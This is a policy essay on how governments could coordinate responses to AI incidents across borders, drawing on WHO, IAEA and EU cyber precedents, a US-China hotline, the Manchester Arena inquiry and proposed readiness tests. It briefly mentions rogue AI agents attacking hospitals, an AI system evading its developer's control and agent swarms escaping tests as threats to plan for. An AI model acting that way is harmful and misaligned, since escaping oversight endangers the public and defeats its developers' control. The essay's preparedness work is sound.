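If AI agents that an American company runs on rented machines in Finland damaged a hospital in Leeds, a British duty officer might have no legal authority over the company or the machines. Most countries are in a similar position, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI chose to report it. Passing a law that requires foreign developers to attend is much easier than getting one onto a call at 3 am, especially if its own government would prefer it not to join.

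### What can a country without a major developer use?

A country with many customers can put the most pressure on foreign companies by limiting their access to its market. Italy's data protection regulator acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. Within a week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined a video call with the regulator, and the service returned in late April. In August 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and had no legal representative in the country. X named a representative about three weeks later.

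Both countries got somebody to answer, but it took days or weeks, and a company might leave a smaller market instead. Blocking a product also doesn't stop agents that attack from abroad. Control over market access is therefore more useful for securing a named contact in advance than for summoning one during an emergency. The EU's AI Act already requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps documents and deals with the AI Office, but isn't required to have the authority to stop a model. Requiring developers to also name someone with that authority, like the qualified individual for an oil ship, would be a modest change.

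Procurement gives a government leverage only if it could plausibly take its business elsewhere. In a June 2026 debate, an MP told the security minister, Dan Jarvis, that growing dependence on US companies in health, education and security was making Britain vulnerable. Jarvis replied that Britain was trying to build technologies "that no one else can do without", with AI hardware among the most promising. The Netherlands already has something like this, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But no government would withhold chip-making equipment over a missed phone call, so this leverage is more useful for negotiating an arrangement than for enforcing it.

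A court can fine a foreign company's local subsidiary, but the subsidiary's staff may be salespeople with no access to the company's models. Google DeepMind is an exception because its headquarters are in London and many of the people who understand its models work there.

Governments have more direct control over data centres, because they can send orders or the police to a building on their own soil. Australian ministers can authorise orders to operators of critical infrastructure, including some data centres, as a last resort during a serious cyber attack. These powers help only if the agents are running in the country. Researchers quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) say Britain hosts a lot of AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to depend on in a crisis. A University of Surrey white paper describes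 competing directly with American and Chinese investment as nearly impossible for Britain, and discusses cheaper ways to keep some freedom of action.

### How Britain lost and regained access to US models

Britain has relied mainly on voluntary agreements, under which developers let its AI Security Institute test models before release. In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company was offering only to US organisations. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the aim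 was to secure American systems first, which is reasonable if a new model can find flaws that nobody has fixed.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. De Zoete said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the interruption was not total, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model.

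On 12 October, about two and a half weeks after the first reports, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan describes talks with the US government and the developers, held at the United Nations and at a gathering King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Few countries could get that kind of help, and none could arrange it during an attack. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

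A developer gives up less by attending a response than by handing over a model for testing. OpenAI could have checked a server address for a British victim in September without giving anyone in Britain access to its models. Washington might therefore object less, but export controls like those it placed on Anthropic's models in June might still cover technical details that a company gives to foreigners during an incident. An allied government should ask Washington now to give US developers standing permission to search their records, stop their agents and share a short list of technical facts with a foreign victim.

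### The health contact points

Governments have built international alert systems before, and the one for disease has the widest membership. Under the International Health Regulations, each country names a national focal point, an office the WHO can reach at any hour. National officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event. They ask whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the focal point must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human flu, require notification every time.

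The WHO can act on a news report or a tip from a doctor without waiting for a country to come forward. It asks the country's focal point to confirm the report, and the country must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public reports rather than a formal notification. They asked China about the cases on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the deadline. Nobody could penalise China for the delay, but the request did get an answer that the government had not volunteered.

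The focal points are weaker than the rules suggest. A 2021 review found that many lacked the authority or resources to get information from the rest of their own government. The US pipeline coordinator has the same weakness. The system also lost a member when the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

The WHO's right to ask governments for information is the feature most worth copying for AI. Suppose a hospital in Kenya reports an attack by unknown AI agents. Under a similar rule, Kenya's contact point could ask its counterparts in Washington and Beijing to have every large developer search its records, and the counterparts would have to reply by a deadline. Kenya could ask without knowing whose agents they were and before either government had admitted anything.

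### The nuclear conventions

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 for nearly three days. By then radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety. The country responsible must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk, directly or through the agency, what happened, where and when. Each member names a contact that others can reach at any hour. Countries can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, which helped the nuclear powers accept the rest of the convention.

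Under the assistance convention, a country that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it does not have to send help. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory, and the convention provides default rules on costs and on legal immunity for the visiting teams. The IAEA also keeps a register of teams and equipment that members are prepared to lend. Brazil used the convention in 1987, after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and exposed their neighbours to caesium, which killed four people.

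The notification convention's weakness is that it relies on the responsible country to report the accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium at levels too low to endanger health. The IAEA asked its members about the source, but no country reported an accident. Scientists combined measurements from many countries and concluded in 2019 that the release had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, though Russia has denied this.

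An AI convention would have the same problem if a government did not know about an incident or did not want to admit to one. Pooling evidence would again be the remedy, and it should be faster with computer records than with air samples, but it would identify the owner only if the companies renting out the machines took part. The assistance convention would be easier to adapt to AI. Many countries have no AI security institute, and settling in advance who pays, who is in charge and who is liable would let foreign engineers start work on the first day.

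### The EU's cyber crisis network

The EU divides its response to a large cyber attack into three levels. National technical teams exchange evidence and advice through one network. Above them, EU-CyCLONe, the network of national cyber crisis agencies, draws up a shared account of the situation, assesses the likely consequences and advises political leaders. At the top level, ministers and ambassadors coordinate through the Council of the EU. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, provides the secretariat for both networks.

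Governments started EU-CyCLONe in 2020, and a directive that took effect in 2023 gave it a legal basis. An incident counts as large-scale if it exceeds one country's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two countries. In June 2025 the Council adopted a new blueprint for cyber crises, replacing one from 2017. The blueprint sets out who does what from detection to recovery, and recommends common terms, secure communications and closer contact with military bodies, including NATO. It is a recommendation, so it gives nobody new powers over governments or companies.

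The network's record is hard to judge, partly because no attack has yet overwhelmed several member states at once. The technical teams have worked together on real problems, such as the flaw in the widely used Log4j software in December 2021, but most of what is publicly known about the higher levels comes from exercises.

The simplest way to connect AI developers to this system would be for the AI Office to join EU-CyCLONe's calls whenever AI agents may be involved, and to bring in the developers' EU representatives. The EU also has a Cybersecurity Reserve of private firms contracted to help countries and EU bodies during serious incidents. Adding a few firms that know how to trace and contain AI agents would give a small member state another source of help if the developer did not answer.

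### When should an incident go abroad?

A contact point needs a rule for when to use it. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) proposed one in April, in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They reviewed the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's reporting law and the emergency rules of other fields. They derived eight criteria from these and arranged them as a flowchart. They then applied the flowchart to ten real incidents, varying the details to see when the result would change.

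*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) sets out a sequence of checks for making that decision. The user first checks that AI helped to cause the incident and that the incident is within scope, which excludes military use. Three kinds of event then call for telling other countries immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. For anything else, the user asks whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires action abroad, and whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. A near miss also calls for a warning if it exposes a weakness that other developers may share.

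The three possible results are "escalation", which mobilises other countries, an "alert", which passes on information or asks for support, and no action. An alert is also appropriate when the affected country lacks the legal power to make a foreign developer fix the problem. The Medicare breach fits this fairly well, since the agent had stopped but Australia had no legal power to compel OpenAI.

The team found three ways in which rules can miss incidents when developers decide what to pass on. The first is to wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see somebody steal a model's weights but can't see what the thief does next, so proof of harm may arrive only once the damage is permanent. The immediate triggers are meant to fix this.

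Other rules apply to each incident separately, so they miss harm, such as political manipulation, that builds up across many small events. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping events that share a cause and fall within a set period. Even that would miss some campaigns. A set of influence operations linked to Russian military intelligence left no sign in any developer's systems, and it took intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors to find it.

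The third problem is legal wording that nobody can apply quickly. The AI Act, for example, counts certain breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents. An engineer working at night cannot decide whether such a breach has occurred, so officials should choose measurable criteria beforehand to use instead.

The immediate triggers are the most useful part, and they are consistent with the case for calling people out before harm is certain. The testing is more limited, because the team that designed the flowchart also tested it, and on just ten incidents. The team deliberately left each government to set its own threshold values, so two countries could adopt the same flowchart and still disagree about the same attack. Excluding military use is also difficult in practice, because a victim may not know for days whether an army sent the agents.

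### Agreements drafted before they are needed

Chatham House argues that governments should draft agreements now so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch during a crisis. It recommends leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who bears the cost, until there is the political will to settle them. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments would agree to it.

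A draft treaty needs a fixed core that states the main duties and how countries will carry them out. Governments should be able to choose the remaining parts to suit the crisis, and existing bodies should enforce the treaty where possible. Some preparation needs no treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks that AI causes.

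The nuclear conventions are better evidence for this approach than Kigali, because they were a response to an emergency. The two treaties took only five months, but the drafters could build on guidelines the IAEA had published on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985. Those guidelines were voluntary, and governments were willing to be bound only after Chernobyl.

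Chatham House also looked at who talked to whom in past crises. During the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, technical experts in different countries could work together outside normal diplomacy. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators gave technical experts a larger role. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments set up central channels between scientists and decision-makers. These networks helped, but relying on a new one to form in time would be risky because AI agents can move from one company to another within a day.

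The think tank therefore proposes cross-border teams of experts who would diagnose an incident and help to contain it. The network of national AI institutes could host them, starting with allies that already share intelligence. This is realistic and would quickly bring in Britain, Japan and perhaps Australia. But it would leave out China and depend on the American institute being free to share what it knows, which nobody could take for granted after September.

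### The Manchester Compact and American opposition

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four principles that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out on 30 November: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

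None of the four principles commits a company or a government to join a response. The "step in" principle could become such a commitment, but only if someone writes down who steps in and how quickly. Leaders would not agree the compact until a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world cannot wait until then to act.

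The United States is the larger obstacle. President Trump called worldwide AI rules a "globalist scheme" in September, and in November he told leaders at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations. The US stayed away from its 2025 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join the declaration there. But the US has not abandoned the forum. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that it chose AI as a focus for its own year as chair.

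Trump objects to rules that would restrain American companies. A list of phone numbers and a promise to answer them would restrain nobody until something had gone wrong. Britain would do well to offer these as a separate text, which the US could sign while rejecting the rest of the compact. The US agreement with China on a hotline suggests that it might sign.

### Could China and the United States share a line?

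The United States and China first explored a channel for AI emergencies in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Interest revived in spring 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

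In September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which are almost identical except that one says "SI" and the other "AI". But on 17 November, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow a warning (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

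Rival governments have kept emergency communication channels before while agreeing on little else. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

The precedent with China is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. So the agreement needs to require both sides to answer. It would also help to have the line run by technicians who exchange test messages every week, because politicians are more likely to refuse a call to show displeasure.

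The case for a direct line between governments is strongest when an accident could look like an attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals for the US and Chinese governments by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to judge whether the other side had ordered it. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for such cases.

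In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a lower trigger for ordinary incidents: an agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover more incidents and give the technicians regular work. Given how many systems agents entered in 2026, it might also produce more reports than they can handle, so daily summaries could cover minor intrusions that have ended.

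A first warning could be very short, though even a short one would give something away.

| What the message says | Why the other side needs it | What the sender may fear |
|---|---|---|
| When the activity began and which network addresses it came from | To find the agents in its own records | Showing which networks its agencies can watch |
| Whether the agents have stopped | To decide whether to disconnect its systems | Admitting that a leading company has lost control |
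| That nobody ordered the activity | To avoid answering an accident as if it were an attack | That silence about some other incident will look like a confession |
| A technician to ring | To compare evidence | Giving foreign intelligence a way to approach its experts |

The message can leave out the model's name, its abilities and the hardware it runs on. American officials would worry most about revealing what an unreleased model can do, or which software flaws its agents had found. Chinese officials would have particular reason to withhold details of the hardware. The chips might be ones that the US forbids China to buy, or they might be in one of the overseas data centres that the US targeted in November, when it tightened its limits on rented computing power.

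The American and Chinese governments cannot pass on warnings they have not received, so, as Triolo points out, both would first need domestic rules making large AI companies report serious incidents. Neither has a rule that would help here, since China's reporting duty falls on the victim's network and the United States has no federal rule. If Chinese officials had asked in mid-July whether the agents in Hugging Face's servers were American, Washington would have had to say it did not know.

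## Do those who are bound turn up and perform?

Since 2005, British law has required the emergency services in each area to co-operate on planning. But when a suicide bomber attacked a concert at the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, the first fire engine took more than two hours to arrive. The public inquiry describes in unusual detail how responders failed despite having a duty, plans and plenty of practice.

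### The Manchester Arena attack

The bomb exploded at 10.31 pm in the City Room, a foyer where parents were waiting to collect their children. It killed 22 people and injured 237. The police, ambulance and fire services were all Category 1 responders. They had adopted JESIP, a set of national principles for working together, under which commanders should meet in one place, share what they know and assess the risk jointly.

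The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, reconstructed the response minute by minute.

| Service | First to arrive | Declared a major incident | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Transport Police | 10.32 pm, an officer in the City Room | 10.39 pm | The senior officer it appointed to command at the scene arrived at 1.23 am |
| Greater Manchester Police | 10.41 pm, armed response vehicles | 12.57 am | Its duty officer declared a terrorist emergency without telling the other services |
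| North West Ambulance Service | 10.42 pm, one paramedic | 10.45 pm | Only three paramedics ever entered the City Room |
| Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service | 12.36 am | None in the inquiry's chronology | Crews gathered at a fire station away from the arena |

Armed police quickly established that there were no gunmen in the City Room. At 10.47 pm the force's duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to an attack by armed terrorists on the move. This matters to other services because it affects where unprotected rescuers may work. A fire officer at police headquarters heard about the declaration at 12.15 am. At about the same time, the fire control room told another fire officer that the police had not declared Operation Plato. The ambulance commander at the arena learned of the declaration at 12.54 am.

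Sexton was commanding the whole police response as well as the firearms operation. The fire service's liaison officer could not get through to him and sent crews to a fire station further from the arena than where some of them had started. The transport police chose a car park as the meeting point and the ambulance service chose a different fire station, so the commanders never assembled in one place. They did not hold a joint strategic meeting until 4.15 am.

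The police commander in the City Room thought it was safe enough for ordinary rescuers, but nobody asked him. Only one paramedic was in the room for the first 44 minutes. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. The inquiry concluded that John Atkinson would probably have survived with a better response, and that there was a remote possibility Saffie-Rose Roussos could have been saved.

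The responders were willing to go. Firefighters told the inquiry they were angry and ashamed that they had not been there to help. A stronger duty to attend would have made little difference to crews who were waiting for permission to go. They needed someone to give them accurate information and tell them where to meet.

### The exercises that found the faults

Greater Manchester Police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the previous two years, so lack of practice was not the problem either. In May 2016, one of the largest, Winchester Accord, simulated an attack on a shopping centre. A police inspector refused to let ambulance and fire crews in, which delayed the exercise by 90 minutes, according to ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021). Two months later, another exercise simulated a terrorist attack in the City Room itself, The Independent reported.

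In November 2016 the police inspectorate warned Greater Manchester Police that a terrorist attack could overwhelm its duty officer, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*. On the night of the bombing, the force still had three plans for Operation Plato, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which to follow (Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*).

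The chairman of the local resilience forum, which might have pressed for changes, said nobody had told him about any problems in the 2016 exercise. BBC News' *Manchester Arena Inquiry* reported evidence that a fear of seeming rude could stop agencies from criticising one another. British Transport Police also went to only three of the forum's nine meetings in the two years before the attack (Wadhera, 2021, *Police failed to share vital information after Manchester Arena attack, inquiry told*).

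The inquiry made 149 recommendations. It asked the government to consider letting forum leaders compel senior representatives to attend and having the forums independently inspected. It also called for reliable systems for ensuring that agencies fix the faults exercises reveal, and suggested a national standard for holding the first joint strategic meeting within two hours. In July 2026, forums still could not direct their members.

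An AI response run by a single duty officer at a cyber agency would have the same weakness as Sexton's post. The officer might have to take the victim's call, send the call-out, chair the meeting and handle confidential customer names. Two people should share this work from the start, one to chair and one to send messages and check that every member has received them. The inquiry similarly suggested that ambulance and fire control rooms consider giving one person the sole job of collecting and sharing information.

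### How nuclear plants prove they are ready

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires plants to show in practice, not just in a written plan, that they can respond. Every two years, each plant must hold a full exercise with surrounding state and local authorities. Between exercises, it must hold drills, including at least one that combines several of the main emergency tasks. Staff also test their communication links with nearby governments every month.

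The scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle. One must involve an armed attack, and another little or no release of radiation, so that staff do not learn to expect a release every time. Guidance from 1980 also called for plants to start some exercises at night and hold some without warning.

NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff, while FEMA grades the surrounding authorities. The company must then critique its own performance, and the inspectors check whether it noticed the mistakes they saw. Failing to notice a mistake can count against the company even when the mistake itself would not. This is a sensible way to discourage the politeness that hid problems in Manchester.

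FEMA expects authorities to correct the most serious faults within 120 days. The NRC can require a repeat exercise if the first fails to show that the plan works. If the NRC finds that preparedness around a plant is inadequate and the problem remains four months later, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action.

The NRC also tracks performance over two-year periods. At least 90% of a plant's emergency classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public should be accurate and on time. At least 80% of its key emergency staff should have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event. Plants that fall below either figure get extra inspections.

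These scores probably overstate the plants' readiness, because companies write the scenarios and staff usually know the date of the main exercise. The scores also have not been checked against performance in a recent General Emergency. They are still much better evidence of readiness than a signed plan.

The licence condition also gives leverage to anyone whose help the company needs. New York State and Suffolk County refused to join emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the finished reactor never entered commercial operation. If a government let an AI developer train models only if its cloud provider attended exercises, the provider would gain similar leverage. Each organisation should therefore answer for its own attendance.

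### Do exercises improve real responses?

There is more evidence that exercises teach participants something than that they save lives, and a good performance in a drill does not show that someone will do well in a disaster. In 2004 Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of training hospital staff for incidents with many casualties. Some suggested that drills helped staff learn disaster procedures, but the studies were too weak and too different from one another to support a firm conclusion.

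Skryabina and colleagues came closer to measuring a real response in 2020, when they studied health staff who had dealt with the Manchester bombing. Staff generally thought earlier exercises had helped them. But staff were judging their own performance afterwards, and those who had taken part may have been better prepared for other reasons. A controlled trial would be hard to run because major emergencies are rare and nobody can assign them at random.

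The case for using exercises to find faults is stronger, although organisations often don't fix the faults. In July 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans, but they had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck 13 months later. A British pandemic exercise in 2016, Cygnus, produced 22 recommendations, and the government had completed eight of them by June 2020. An AI exercise could easily end the same way, with a frank report that no company or ministry has to act on.

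Attendance is easier to test than performance. In a study published in 2005, RAND researchers phoned 19 US local health agencies with invented reports of urgent disease and timed how long it took to reach someone who could act. Results varied widely. Such calls show whether anyone would answer a doctor who reported an outbreak, but not whether the agency would control it.

### What has anyone rehearsed for AI?

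The best-known government exercises are CISA's. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies attended the first, held in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. For four hours they discussed a simulated cyber attack involving an AI-enabled system, what information they would share and how government and industry would work together. A second exercise, held that September at Scale AI's San Francisco offices, simulated an incident in the financial sector.

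The main public result was CISA's collaboration playbook of January 2025, which contains no scores for the participants. The exercises may well have introduced people who would need one another in a crisis. But the organisers could not learn from a scheduled discussion in one building who would answer a call at 3 am. The first exercise also focused on attacks against AI systems rather than attacks by them.

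No government appears to have published the results of an exercise in which real developers had to trace and stop escaped agents. AI institutes from several countries held a joint exercise in July 2025 to practise evaluating agents, not responding to an emergency. The World Internet Conference's study counts the countries that have joined multinational exercises with an AI scenario but does not score their performance.

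Companies hold their own exercises. NDTV reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams work through a range of possible scenarios. AI companies are considering scenarios that include a swarm of agents escaping an internal test and a cyber attack that disrupts banks, electricity or water. Executives are also planning for the politics, because they expect a disaster to prompt new laws and want to influence them. OpenAI gave no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its teams practise calling a competitor or handing evidence to a victim.

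Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities. For the first time, officials had a red team look for weaknesses in it. The Cabinet Office led the work with support from the Government Office for Science, according to Mengesha and colleagues. They consider the assessment the only way Britain can currently prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk.

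Nobody is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments. Mengesha and colleagues describe how officials carried out the assessment but report no ratings from it. Even a good rating would be weak evidence that an American developer could find its agents in a British hospital's records.

### What should an AI arrangement measure?

The standards below are proposals for a first year of testing.

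| What to measure | Test | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Ring every contact point once a month at a random hour | A trained person answers within 15 minutes |
| Joining | Hold four unannounced call-outs a year, at least two of them at night or on a weekend | 95% of members have a representative on the call within 30 minutes |
| Authority | Ask each representative to pause a harmless test or suspend a dummy account | The representative does it within 15 minutes without asking permission |
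| Searching | Circulate invented attack records containing an address from one member's own or rented machines | That member finds the match within two hours |
| Sharing information | Change an important fact during the exercise, then ask everyone for the latest position | Every member has the new fact within 15 minutes |
| Fixing faults | Count the faults still open a year after an exercise | No serious fault remains open |

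The authority test matters most. Attendance alone would have earned OpenAI the top score for its response to the alert of 27 June 2026. Asking representatives whether they have authority is also not enough, because they may not discover the limits of their authority until they try to use it.

The lead agency should publish results for each company, because an average can hide a serious gap. If 12 members each independently have a 90% chance of joining on time, the chance that all 12 will is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Most responses would not need all 12 to stay. But in an attack by unidentified agents, nobody knows at first which company the response cannot do without, and that company has a 10% chance of not joining on time.

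A few successful tests are also weak evidence that a company is reliable. A company that answers only 80% of calls on time has a 41% chance of passing four tests in a row, but a 7% chance of passing 12. The phone tests should therefore be monthly, although full call-outs would be too disruptive to hold that often. Small exercises can be held often. In January and February 2022, emergency services in Greater Manchester held four classroom-based exercises on terrorist attacks, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service.

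Manchester's exercises were wasted mainly because the faults they found went unfixed. Counting the faults still open after a year would expose that failure. By the month of the bombing, that count would have included the overloaded duty officer. Each fault needs a named person responsible for fixing it, and the agency should close it only after a repeat test. Changing a document should not be enough to close a fault, since Greater Manchester Police already had more plans for Operation Plato than it could use.

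Someone outside the arrangement should do the grading, because the lead agency will make mistakes too and companies may hesitate to criticise an agency that regulates them. A national audit office could do it with help from engineers who do not work for any of the members. It should publish attendance figures and the number of open faults but keep technical weaknesses confidential until they are fixed.

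Companies will learn to do well in the tests, for example by putting their best staff on call whenever they expect one. Random dates would make that harder, and real call-outs should count towards the same scores. The scenarios also need to be replaced regularly. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities from the 2000s involved terrorism, and that the list outlasted the threats it was based on. At least one AI exercise a year should use an incident from the previous 12 months, and another should use one that has not happened yet.
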